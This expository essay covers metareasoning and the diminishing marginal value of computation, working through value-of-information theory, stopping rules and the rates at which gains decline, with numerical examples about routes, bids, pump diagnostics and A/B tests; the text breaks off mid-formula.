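# The diminishing marginal value of computation, and the goals that keep it positive

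## What is the value of a computation, and when does an agent stop thinking?

Metareasoning is the study of how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to think about, and when to stop thinking and act. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Before it acts, it can usually think a little more, by simulating the outcome of one of its options or by looking a few moves further ahead in a game. Each such step is a *computation*. In this field, a computation is valuable because it can change which action the agent chooses.

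Economists call the gain from one more unit of something its *marginal value*. The marginal value of computation usually falls as an agent keeps thinking, so most agents reach a point where they do better to act. It is less clear that every agent must reach one. If a goal has no upper limit, or if the agent can never be certain of having met it, another computation may always be of some use. But a computation can be useful without being worth the time and resources it takes, so showing that it is worth them requires a separate argument.

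The theory began in decision analysis, a branch of engineering that puts money values on uncertain choices. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, showed how to calculate what removing an uncertainty is worth. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, applied the same reasoning to calculations, and in the same year the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way to control search in chess programs. Good also distinguished Type I rationality, which follows decision theory however much inference that requires, from Type II, which takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea in the 1980s. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied it to urgent medical decisions, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used it to steer a program that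 played Othello. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, contrast this tradition with a later one, in which Go programs chose their simulations using rules designed for gamblers choosing among slot machines. Those rules assume an endless series of trials, so they don't specify when to stop.

### Thinking as a change of belief

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run simulations, each of which gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city, but she has time for only a few. The simulations don't affect the tornado, only her beliefs about the damage, and she uses those beliefs to decide which cities to evacuate.

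The formal theory therefore treats the agent's beliefs as the state of the problem. Call the present beliefs b. The agent can run a computation c, which moves it to new beliefs b′, or it can stop and take the action that looks best under b. Let U(b) stand for the expected utility of that best-looking action. If the agent runs one computation and then acts, the computation is worth

value of c = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

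where E is an average over the results that the computation might give, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each of them beforehand. The first two terms make up the *gross gain*, the expected improvement in the decision. Subtracting the cost leaves the *net gain*.

Some computations are worth running only because of others that they make worthwhile. Russell and Wefald therefore defined the *value of computation* more broadly, and Callaway and colleagues follow them:

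VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here V(b′) is the most the agent can expect from b′ onwards, either by acting at once or by computing further in the best possible way, after deducting for the computation used. The agent therefore keeps running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts.

### Two routes and one simulation

Suppose a driver must cross a city. The motorway always takes 40 minutes. The bridge takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is congested, and the driver thinks there is a 60% chance that it is clear. The bridge's expected time is then 42 minutes, so without further thought the driver takes the motorway. Each minute saved counts as one unit of utility.

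The driver can also run a traffic simulation that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the bridge is clear or congested. The driver expects it to answer "clear" with probability 0.56. That answer would raise the chance of a clear bridge to about 86% and cut the bridge's expected time to 34.3 minutes, so the driver would switch to the bridge. If the answer were "congested", the driver would stay with the motorway, which takes 40 minutes. The average over both cases is 36.8 minutes, a gross gain of 3.2 minutes. If the simulation takes one minute to run, the net gain is 2.2 minutes. If it takes four minutes, the net gain is minus 0.8 minutes, even though the simulation is just as informative.

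A less accurate simulation can have no value. The bridge becomes the better choice only when its chance of being clear exceeds two thirds, and a simulation that is right 55% of the time can raise that chance from 60% to 65% at most. The driver's choice therefore stays the same, and the gross gain is zero. But two such simulations that both gave "clear" would raise the chance to 69% and reverse the choice. A driver who judged each computation as if it were the last would miss this, which is why the full definition counts later steps. If the motorway took only 25 minutes, even a perfect forecast for the bridge would have no value, because the bridge could never be the faster route.

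### Where thinking stops paying

Matheson worked through the case of a company bidding for a contract. The company believes its costs are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of $281,250. Before bidding, it can draw random samples from a detailed model of its own costs, and each sample gives it a little information about whether those costs will be low or high. The analysis costs $400 to set up and $350 per sample.

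| Samples | Expected profit before analysis costs | Gain from the latest sample | Total cost of analysis | Expected profit after analysis costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $281,250 | – | $0 | $281,250 |
| 1 | $282,400 | $1,150 | $750 | $281,650 |
| 2 | $283,080 | $680 | $1,100 | $281,980 |
| 3 | $283,520 | $440 | $1,450 | $282,070 |
| 4 | $283,830 | $310 | $1,800 | $282,030 |
| 5 | $284,060 | $230 | $2,150 | $281,910 |

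The third sample adds $440 to expected profit and costs $350, but the fourth adds only $310 for the same price, so the *stopping point* is three samples. The fourth and fifth samples would still improve the bid, so a company that looked only at the second column would keep sampling. Matheson also priced a prototype that would reveal the exact cost of the work. It would raise expected profit to $291,667, more than any amount of sampling could, but at $20,000 it would leave the company worse off than if it had done no analysis.

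### The ceiling on all thinking

An agent can work out in advance the most that further thinking could be worth. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who reveals the truth about an uncertain quantity. The *value of perfect information* is the expected utility of choosing with that knowledge minus the expected utility of choosing now. With a clairvoyant's help, the driver would take the bridge whenever it was clear and the motorway otherwise, and the trip would average 34 minutes instead of 40, so no amount of simulation can save more than six minutes on average. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal that nobody can build but that engineers can compare real machines with.

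The ceiling depends on what the agent could do with the answer, and only partly on how uncertain the agent is. In Howard's analysis of the bidding problem Matheson also used, the company's range of uncertainty about the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range for its own cost, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much (about $281,000 against $10,400). This is because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost only saves it from some bad bargains.

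The ceiling is often lower still for an agent that can reason but cannot gather new evidence. Horvitz and colleagues define the value of perfect computation as what the agent would gain if it could finish all its reasoning instantly. Finishing the reasoning does not settle facts that the agent's evidence leaves open. In Matheson's case, the company would learn from a complete analysis which of two cost distributions applied, a gain of about $3,500, but it would not learn what the work would actually cost. About 15 samples would capture 99% of that gain.

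The ceiling also limits how long a rational agent thinks. Hay and colleagues proved that if every computation costs the same amount, the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that cost. If each simulation takes the driver one minute, the average is at most six. A single run can exceed this limit. In one of their examples, the agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. Good and bad results for the second option may keep cancelling out, and each time they do, it is worth looking again. No fixed number of steps is certain to be enough, but the chance of a long run falls exponentially with its length, and the agent eventually stops with probability one.

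The proof covers a single decision with bounded utilities. An agent can keep computing indefinitely at a positive net gain only if utilities are unbounded, new decisions keep arriving, or the utility lost to each computation shrinks towards zero.

### Free information never hurts an ideal agent

When a computation costs nothing, a theorem settles the matter. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the argument. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all the results the observation might have had. An agent that observes first can pick a separate action for each result. It could still pick the same action every time, so it can do no worse. In symbols,

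Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

where f(j, k) is the utility expected from action j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result. The left side is strictly greater unless one and the same action is best whatever the result. That exception is the driver's weak simulation again.

Good's proof answered a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument before Good, in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence that leaves the agent unsure what it has learned, such as a glimpse in poor light.

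However, the theorem holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion plainly false and examines what the proof presupposes. One presupposition is that learning does not itself change the value of the actions, and this is easy to violate in daily life. For example, hearing the end of a detective story before opening the book lowers the value of reading it.

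The theorem doesn't apply directly to thinking, because the ideal agent of textbook decision theory has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence and would gain nothing from a computation. Horvitz and colleagues solve this by treating the answer a finished computation would give as an unknown to which the agent assigns probabilities. Each partial result is then evidence about that answer, so the theorem applies. But its guarantee is only as reliable as the agent's probabilities. A driver who believes a simulation is 80% accurate, when it is wrong more often than right, will expect to gain from running it but will lose on average.

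The value of further computation can therefore "stay positive" in two senses. For an ideal agent, the gross gain stays above zero as long as some possible result would change its choice. The net gain stays above zero only if the improvement exceeds the cost every time. For Matheson's company, the fourth sample has a positive gross gain but not a positive net gain.

### What thinking costs

A computation costs money, like Matheson's $350 per sample. It also takes time and uses energy, which matters to a robot that uses the same battery to plan its route and drive its wheels. Computation can carry risk too, because a buyer who is still comparing mortgages may lose the house to someone who has stopped comparing.

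Of the drawbacks of further computation, Horvitz and colleagues studied delay most closely. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing and nobody treats her, she may suffer cardiac arrest. If they are not failing, ventilation may needlessly lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. Treatment is the better choice once the probability of respiratory failure passes a threshold. The program computes an upper and a lower bound on that probability, and on the hardware of the time the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. As the program runs, the benefit of treating a patient who needs it shrinks, until treatment is no better than doing nothing. In sample runs, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the computation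 was complete. If delay does not move the threshold, then once both bounds lie on the same side of it, more precision cannot change the advice and further computation only delays the decision.

Deciding whether to think also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, so an agent that tried to follow the stopping rule exactly could spend all its time on the rule. Practical systems approximate the rule instead. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of a computation from the penalty for performing it, the gain from a single step and the value of perfect information. On a simple problem of when to stop deliberating, the program came within about 5% of the best possible performance at every penalty they tried.

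### Using computing power and acquiring it

So far the agent has had a fixed machine and has only decided how much to use it. Russell and Subramanian build this into their standard of rationality. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program does as well as any program could on the machine it has, in the environment it faces. Whether to get a bigger machine is a separate decision. Let W(M) be the expected utility that the agent can reach with machine M after paying the running costs. A larger machine M′ is worth acquiring only if

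W(M′) − W(M) > the cost of acquiring M′, including the risk

With a phone that runs the 80% simulation in one minute, the driver gains 2.2 minutes per trip. A phone that ran the same simulation instantly would raise this to 3.2, so the upgrade is worth one minute per trip. An instant, perfect forecast would add at most 3.8 minutes to the current 2.2. But hardware lasts, so its value adds up over all the decisions it is used for. Someone who makes the trip 200 times a year would save more than three hours annually with the faster phone.

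The free-information theorem applies to observations that use no resources and change nothing else in the world. Computing on an idle processor may come close to that, but the theorem does not support acquiring more processors, which takes money and time, can fail, and may provoke opposition from others who want the same hardware. A driver who crosses the city twice a year has good reason to run the simulation both times but hardly any reason to buy the new phone.

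## Why does the gain from further thinking usually fall?

The gain from further thinking usually falls mainly because the total gain is limited. By Good's theorem, an ideal agent's gross gains are never negative, and their sum cannot exceed the value of perfect information. If that value is finite, the gains must shrink towards zero, because infinitely many gains above any fixed positive size would eventually add up to more than that value.

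The ceiling also limits the number of large gains. Thinking could save the driver in the previous section at most six minutes on average. If the driver plans a series of simulations in advance, at most six of them can save a minute or more each, and at most 60 can save six seconds or more each. If no gain is larger than the one before it, the nth gain is at most the ceiling divided by n. Callaway and colleagues plot an example in which an agent chooses among three actions. The expected quality of its decision rises with every computation and levels off towards the value of perfect information.

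This argument allows a small gain to come before a large one, and in some decisions the gains rise at first. The argument also fails when the value of perfect information is infinite, as it may be for a goal with no upper limit. But Callaway and colleagues note that when the gains fall from the start, the agent can judge each computation as if it were the last and still stop at the right point.

### Nine readings

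Suppose an engineer must decide which of two pumps has failed, and each is equally likely to be the one. Repairing the failed pump is worth $1,000, and repairing the other is worth nothing. She can run a diagnostic program that identifies the failed pump 80% of the time. Each run costs $5 and uses fresh random inputs, so the errors are independent. She decides in advance how many times to run the program, then repairs the pump identified in the majority of runs.

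| Readings | Accuracy | Gain from the latest step | Cost of the latest step | Expected value after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | – | $500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | $300 | $5 | $795 |
| 3 | 0.896 | $96 | $10 | $881 |
| 5 | 0.942 | $46 | $10 | $917 |
| 7 | 0.967 | $25 | $10 | $932 |
| 9 | 0.980 | $14 | $10 | $935 |
| 11 | 0.988 | $8 | $10 | $933 |

It is best to stop after nine readings, because the tenth and eleventh would together add $8 to the expected value of the repair but cost $10. The value of perfect information is $500, and nine readings capture $480 of it.

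The table counts readings in pairs because an even-numbered reading adds nothing on its own. If the second reading agrees with the first, the engineer's choice stays the same. If it disagrees, she has to guess between the two pumps and is right half the time. Her accuracy with two readings is therefore 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same as with one. Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that any even number of readings is as accurate as one fewer. Deleting a random reading from an even set leaves a clear majority in place and turns a tie into a correct majority half the time, just as a coin toss would settle the tie correctly half the time.

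The gain from each added pair follows a formula. The m-th pair after the first reading raises accuracy by

C(2m − 1, m) × 0.16^m × 0.6

where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of 2m − 1. Before the m-th pair arrives, the engineer has 2m − 1 readings. Two more can change her decision only if one pump leads by a single reading and both new readings name the other. When the leader is the wrong pump, two correct readings rescue the decision. When the leader is the right pump, two wrong readings spoil it. Each arrangement of the earlier readings contributes 0.16^m × 0.8 to the rescues and 0.16^m × 0.2 to the spoiled decisions, and the difference between them gives the factor 0.6.

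The formula also explains why the gain falls. Another pair of readings can change the result only when the vote is decided by one, and such votes become rarer as readings accumulate. Three readings split two to one 48% of the time, but nine split five to four only 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the tenth and eleventh readings cannot change the engineer's decision.

These gains are averages the engineer can calculate before she starts, and the gain in a single run can be quite different. If her first two readings disagree, a third is worth $300, as much as the first, because the odds are even again. That happens 32% of the time, so the third reading's average value, calculated in advance, is only $96.

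### Exponential decline

The engineer's gains follow a general law. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, study an agent who chooses from a finite list of actions when the world is in one of a finite number of states. Each state has one best action. Before choosing, the agent buys n signals, which are independent of one another given the true state. Let V(n) be the agent's expected utility with n signals, before paying for them, and V* its expected utility with perfect information. When n is large, the shortfall from perfect information is approximately

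V* − V(n) ≈ c × ρⁿ / √n

and the gain from one more signal is approximately

V(n + 1) − V(n) ≈ c × (1 − ρ) × ρⁿ / √n

The constant c depends on the agent's stakes and prior beliefs. The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the signals. It measures how much the signals that one state produces resemble those that the other produces. For two states L and H,

ρ = the minimum, over t between 0 and 1, of Σₓ f(x|L)^t × f(x|H)^(1−t)

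where f(x|L) is the probability of signal x in state L, and the sum becomes an integral if signals vary continuously. If both states produced every signal with the same probability, ρ would be 1 and no number of signals would help. The less the two patterns overlap, the closer ρ comes to 0. For the engineer's readings the minimum is at t = ½, where ρ = 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. It is a coincidence that this equals the program's reliability, since a program that was right 90% of the time would have a ρ of 0.6. Each further pair of readings multiplies the shortfall by roughly 0.8², or 0.64. The gains in the table fall somewhat faster than that because of the square root.

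The decline is exponential because an agent with many signals makes the wrong choice only if an unusually large share of them mislead it, and the probability of such a sample shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each additional signal. Moscarini and Smith took this result from large deviation theory, which studies how quickly the probability of an unusual average falls as the sample grows. They extended it from the total value of a sample to the value of its last signal, and proved that from some point on, every signal is worth less than the one before.

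Under these assumptions the gain never reaches zero. The fiftieth added pair of readings would still be worth about five billionths of a dollar to the engineer. An agent with free computation would therefore never have a reason to stop, while an agent that pays even a little stops early. Moscarini and Smith showed that at a low price p per signal, the agent buys approximately

n ≈ log(1/p) / log(1/ρ)

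signals, and with a correction for the square root their formula is accurate to within one signal. Demand grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so each tenfold price cut adds roughly the same number of signals. If the engineer's readings cost 50 cents instead of $5, she would take 19 instead of 9. At 5 cents she would take 27. Raising the stakes tenfold has the same effect as cutting the price tenfold.

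As a result, once a signal is accurate enough, agents buy less of it as it improves further. At $5 a reading, an engineer whose program was right 90% of the time would stop after five readings, with 99% accuracy. If the program were right only 60% of the time, she would take 23 readings and reach only 84%. The first few accurate computations are valuable, but they leave little for later ones to add.

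### What the theorem assumes

Moscarini and Smith assume that the agent buys all its signals at once. An engineer who looks at each reading before paying for the next does better, because she can buy fewer readings in easy cases and more in close ones. Her best plan is to stop once one pump leads by four readings. She then takes 6.6 readings on average and picks the right pump 99.6% of the time, which raises her expected value after costs from $935 to $963.

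The theorem also excludes signals whose evidence comes in equal steps. The engineer's signal is one of these, because every reading shifts the odds by the same factor of four. Her gains therefore come in pairs rather than smoothly, although the factor of 0.8 per reading still describes the long-run decline.

The assumption of independence matters more, because repeated runs of one program often share its mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the program contains a wrong map of the plant, which makes its runs favour the wrong pump. The gain from each additional run would still shrink towards zero, but the engineer's accuracy would approach 95% instead of 100%.

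Moscarini and Smith prove that when there are more than two possible states, the two that are hardest to tell apart determine how fast the gain from more evidence falls. A doctor who starts with ten possible diagnoses soon rules out most of them, and later tests are useful almost entirely for separating the two most similar diseases. This is true whatever the doctor's initial beliefs, as long as they gave both diseases some chance.

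Choosing among several options by trying each of them out follows a similar pattern. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a method called Successive Rejects, which divides n noisy trials of K options into K − 1 phases and drops the worst-looking option after each phase. The expected loss from recommending the wrong option falls roughly as

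exp(−c × n / (H × ln K))

where c is a constant and H adds up 1/Δ² over the inferior options, Δ being the gap between an option and the best one. Halving every gap quadruples H, so the agent needs four times as many trials to reach the same exponent.

### Close calls slow the decline

The exponential law depends on a finite list of states, because some minimum difference then separates any two of them. But many real quantities vary continuously. The true benefit of a new product design, for example, may be very close to zero, and no fixed number of tests can settle every such case.

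*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) works out a case of this kind. A firm with 1,000 business units can test an innovation in some of them before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere. The firm expects the innovation to lower revenue by 5%, but with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so it may still be profitable. The best test uses about 110 units if testing all 1,000 would cost 1% of revenue, and about 430 if it would cost 0.1%. Cutting the cost to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of units tested by almost four, whereas under the logarithmic law it would add a fixed number of tests.

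Their formula for the value of a test implies that, when n is large, the shortfall from the value of perfect information falls as 1/n, and the gain from one more unit falls as 1/n². With n units, the typical error of the estimate is proportional to 1/√n. The firm is likely to choose wrongly only if the true benefit lies within about that distance of zero. The probability of such a close case is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the cost of choosing wrongly in one, so the expected loss is proportional to 1/n. The firm keeps making mistakes for longer than the engineer does, but its mistakes cost less as n grows.

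The gain falls at the same rate when an agent estimates a quantity. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) studies an agent whose loss is the square of its error, such as a monopolist choosing how much to produce without knowing demand exactly. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and a single observation is as informative as everything the agent already knows, the expected loss after n observations is 1/(n + 1) of the original. The first observation removes half of the original loss, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Every observation shifts the chosen quantity slightly, so the gain doesn't depend on a close vote.

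Hay and colleagues derive a limit on the number of simulations for a similar choice, in which one action succeeds at a known rate and the other at an unknown rate that may be anything from 0 to 1. If a success adds one unit of utility and each simulation subtracts c, the agent never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001. Their earlier example had no such limit, because the unknown rate could take only two values and evenly mixed results returned the agent to its starting estimate. When the rate may be anything from 0 to 1, a long run of evenly mixed results shows that it is close to one half, so each new result moves the estimate less.

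The decline is slower still if close cases are common and every mistake counts equally. Liu considers a program that answers many yes-or-no questions, each by majority vote over n attempts. Its reliability differs between questions, and on some it is barely better than chance. If reliability is spread smoothly around 50%, the gap between the program's accuracy and its long-run accuracy can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. The number of undecided questions shrinks at the same rate as in the firm's problem, but here a wrong answer to a close question counts as much as any other mistake.

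### Easy problems go first

The average failure rate across many problems can fall slowly even when the failure rate on each one falls quickly. Suppose an agent tries a problem repeatedly, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent can recognise a correct solution. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If the agent faces many problems whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts at each problem is 1/(k + 1). It takes 9 attempts per problem to reduce this rate to 10%, and 99 to reduce it to 1%.

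The gain usually falls because the easy problems are solved early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the density of problems with success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to 1/k^b, which is a power law. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies that the density has this form near zero. The evenly spread collection has b = 1. A collection with a larger share of nearly impossible problems has a smaller b and a slower decline. In the paper's data from language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law.

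The same mathematics applies to an agent with a single problem whose difficulty it does not know. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. If the agent initially considers every value of p equally likely, then after k failures it expects the next attempt to succeed with probability 1/(k + 2), which is 1% after 98 failures. The agent's estimate falls even though its actual chance of success on each attempt stays the same.

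### The best of many proposals

Besides judging a fixed set of options, the agent can use computation to generate new ones, such as designs for a bridge or drafts of a proof, and keep the best. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, analysed the same problem in shopping, where a buyer asks several sellers for a price and takes the lowest. If half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3, the buyer expects to pay $2.50 after one inquiry, $2.25 after two and $2.125 after three, so each inquiry saves half as much as the one before.

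Stigler also reported a proof by the economist Robert Solow that the savings shrink whatever the distribution of prices. A new offer helps only by the amount it beats the best offer so far. The best offer never gets worse, so the standard each new one must beat can only stay the same or rise. This argument holds even when quality has no upper limit, as long as the average quality is finite and the proposals come independently from the same source.

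Stigler's figures show how quickly the gains shrink when quality is normally distributed. The best of two draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a single draw, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. Chicago dealers' prices for one model of Chevrolet in February 1959 had a standard deviation of $42. If these prices were normally distributed, a second quotation would save the buyer about $24 on average, a third another $12 and a fourth another $8. A buyer for whom each visit to a dealer cost $10 would therefore stop after three.

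Continuing for much longer brings remarkably little. The best of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The expected quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically with their number whenever the distribution has a thin tail, meaning that exceptionally good proposals become exponentially rare. The proof is short. Let X be the quality of one proposal and M the quality of the best of k. A thin tail means that for some positive t, the average of e^(tX) is finite. Then

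e^(t × E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ k × E[e^(tX)]

The left-hand inequality holds because an exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The right-hand one holds because the largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln k + ln E[e^(tX)]) / t

Only the ln k term grows with the number of proposals. For a normal distribution, choosing the best value of t gives a tighter bound of √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the average.

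The gain from each additional proposal falls far more slowly when quality has a heavy tail than when it is normally distributed. Suppose the chance that a proposal's quality exceeds x falls only as 1/x^α, where α is greater than 1. The quality of the best of k proposals then grows in proportion to k^(1/α). With α = 2, quadrupling the number of proposals doubles the quality of the best one, however many the agent has already generated. Each additional proposal still adds less than the one before, as Solow proved.

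Such tails do seem to occur. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, examined about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and estimated that α for the quality of proposed changes lies between 1 and 2. Most of the total gain therefore comes from rare, large successes. They concluded that Bing should try more ideas and give each a smaller test, since even a small test can detect a very large improvement. Bing can adopt every good change, not just the best, so its total gain should grow faster than the best-of-k formula suggests. But the tail cannot continue forever, because a search engine can improve only so much.

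All these results assume that the agent can tell which proposal is best. If quality and the errors in judging it are both normally distributed with the same spread, the proposal that looks best will bring only about 71% of the improvement that a perfect judge would obtain. Generating more proposals does not close that gap, so the agent may do better to use its next computation to judge the proposals it already has.

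### Looking further ahead

As a planner looks further ahead, the number of possible sequences of actions and outcomes multiplies with each step. In a game with 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, about 24 million of five and 729 million of six. Looking one move further ahead therefore takes about 30 times as much computation. If each extra move of foresight improves play by the same amount, the quality of play grows with the logarithm of the computation.

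Better judgement about which moves to examine reduces the computation a search needs, but that computation still grows exponentially with depth. A program that could safely consider only five moves in each position would see eight moves ahead with less computation than the four-move search. Looking nine moves ahead would still take five times as much computation as looking eight ahead. Callaway and colleagues cite the chess match in which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three, so a difference of almost eight orders of magnitude produced only a narrow victory. The comparison somewhat overstates Kasparov's efficiency, because a grandmaster's brain does far more work on each position than Deep Blue did.

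The value of computation grows logarithmically only if each extra move of foresight is worth about the same. If deeper moves matter less, for example because the opponent's replies become harder to predict, the gains fall faster. But if a forced win lies exactly seven moves ahead, seeing the seventh move is worth more than seeing the six before it.

An agent that can recognise promising lines of inquiry also gets diminishing returns, because it follows the best ones first. If each line yields half as much as the one before, the first three yield at least seven eighths of the total, however many lines follow.

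The gain from further computation also falls when forecasting a chaotic system, in which small errors in describing the present state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches one degree. An initial error of 0.1 degrees allows 3.3 days of useful forecasts, and an error of 0.01 degrees allows 6.6. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same 3.3 days. If ten times the precision takes ten times the computation, the length of the useful forecast grows with the logarithm of the computation. Even this is optimistic, because computation cannot replace missing measurements. An agent that can influence the system may gain more by making it predictable, as engineers do when they dam a river, than by improving the forecast.

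### The shapes compared

How fast the gain declines determines how much more an agent should compute when computation becomes cheaper. If the gain from the nth computation is proportional to 1/n², the agent should do √10, or about 3.2, times as much computation when the price falls to a tenth. The table gives the corresponding figures for large n. The logarithmic patterns appear as 1/n because one more unit of computation raises ln n by about 1/n. In the last two rows, the total gain has no upper limit within the model, although each gain is still smaller than the one before.

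| Gain from the nth computation | What produces it | Best amount when the price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| ρⁿ/√n, or a similar exponential | Independent signals about a finite number of states; repeated attempts at one problem of known difficulty; lines of inquiry whose promise falls by a constant factor | Rises by a roughly fixed number |
| 1/n² | Continuous quantities, where small misjudgements cost little | About 3.2 times as much |
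| 1/n^1.5 | Majority votes on many questions, some very close to 50:50, where every mistake costs the same | About 4.6 times as much |
| 1/n^(b+1) | Repeated attempts at problems of very uneven difficulty | 10^(1/(b+1)) times as much; 3.2 times for b = 1 |
| About 1/n | Best of n proposals with thin-tailed, unlimited quality; search trees with equal gains per level; forecasts of chaotic systems | Up to about 10 times as much |
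| 1/n^(1−1/α) | Best of n proposals with heavy-tailed quality | 10^(α/(α−1)) times as much; 100 times for α = 2 |

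## When does more thinking bring rising gains?

A finite ceiling on the value of thinking means that the gains from additional thinking must eventually shrink, and under the conditions Moscarini and Smith studied, they end up falling exponentially. But the gains may rise first if a little thinking cannot change the agent's choice and more thinking can. Economists call this a *non-concavity*, because a graph of total value against the amount of thinking bends upwards before it levels off.

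### Three readings against a firm belief

Suppose the engineer with two pumps has maintenance records that make her 95% sure pump A has failed. As before, the right repair is worth $1,000 and each reading of her diagnostic program is right 80% of the time. Her odds on pump A are 19 to 1, and each reading that indicates pump B divides them by four. One such reading leaves her 83% sure of pump A, and two leave her 54% sure. She would repair pump A whatever one or two readings showed, so they are worth nothing. Three readings indicating pump B would lower her confidence in pump A to 23%, and she would repair pump B instead.

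If pump B has failed, three readings all name it 51.2% of the time and correct her mistake. If pump A has failed, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time and mislead her. A batch of three therefore changes her chance of being right by

0.05 × 0.512 − 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, which is worth $18. At $5 a reading the batch costs $15, so it pays for itself, although a single reading would simply lose her $5.

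| Readings, fixed in advance | Total gain | Gain from the latest reading | Average gain per reading | Net gain at $5 a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$5.00 |
| 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$10.00 |
| 3 | $18.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 4 | $18.96 | $0.96 | $4.74 | −$1.04 |
| 5 | $30.48 | $11.52 | $6.10 | $5.48 |
| 6 | $31.25 | $0.77 | $5.21 | $1.25 |
| 7 | $38.16 | $6.91 | $5.45 | $3.16 |

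The more certain she is at the start, the longer the initial stretch of worthless readings. If she starts at 99%, she needs four contrary readings to change her mind, and at 99.9% she needs five. When she started from even odds, the first reading was the most valuable.

She does better still if she looks at each reading before paying for the next. Her best plan is to continue until the readings favoring pump A lead by two or those favoring pump B lead by six. This takes 3.6 readings on average and leaves her about $29 better off after costs. The value of computation includes the value of later steps, so it is about $29 for the first reading, even though that reading on its own has a net loss of $5.

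Such cases are common. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) shows that, with two possible states, if more information widens the range of beliefs an agent could end up with, there is always some decision for which the gains rise over a stretch. The engineer's decision changes when her confidence in pump A falls past 50%. Two readings cannot bring it below 54%, but three can.

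### When the first small amount is worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. They measured the amount of information by a number θ (theta), which is 0 when a signal carries no information.

For example, suppose an agent must estimate a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its loss is the square of its error. It receives a signal that is right with probability ½ + θ. Without the signal, it would estimate ½ and lose ¼. With the signal, it estimates ½ + θ or ½ − θ, and its expected loss is ¼ − θ². The gain is therefore θ². Raising the signal's reliability from 50% to 51% gains 0.0001. Raising it from 50% to 60% is ten times the improvement in reliability, but it gains 0.01, which is a hundred times as much.

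Chade and Schlee give an informal version of the proof. With information θ, the agent's expected utility is

V(θ) = Σₛ Σᵧ μ(s) × q(y|s, θ) × u(d(y, θ), s)

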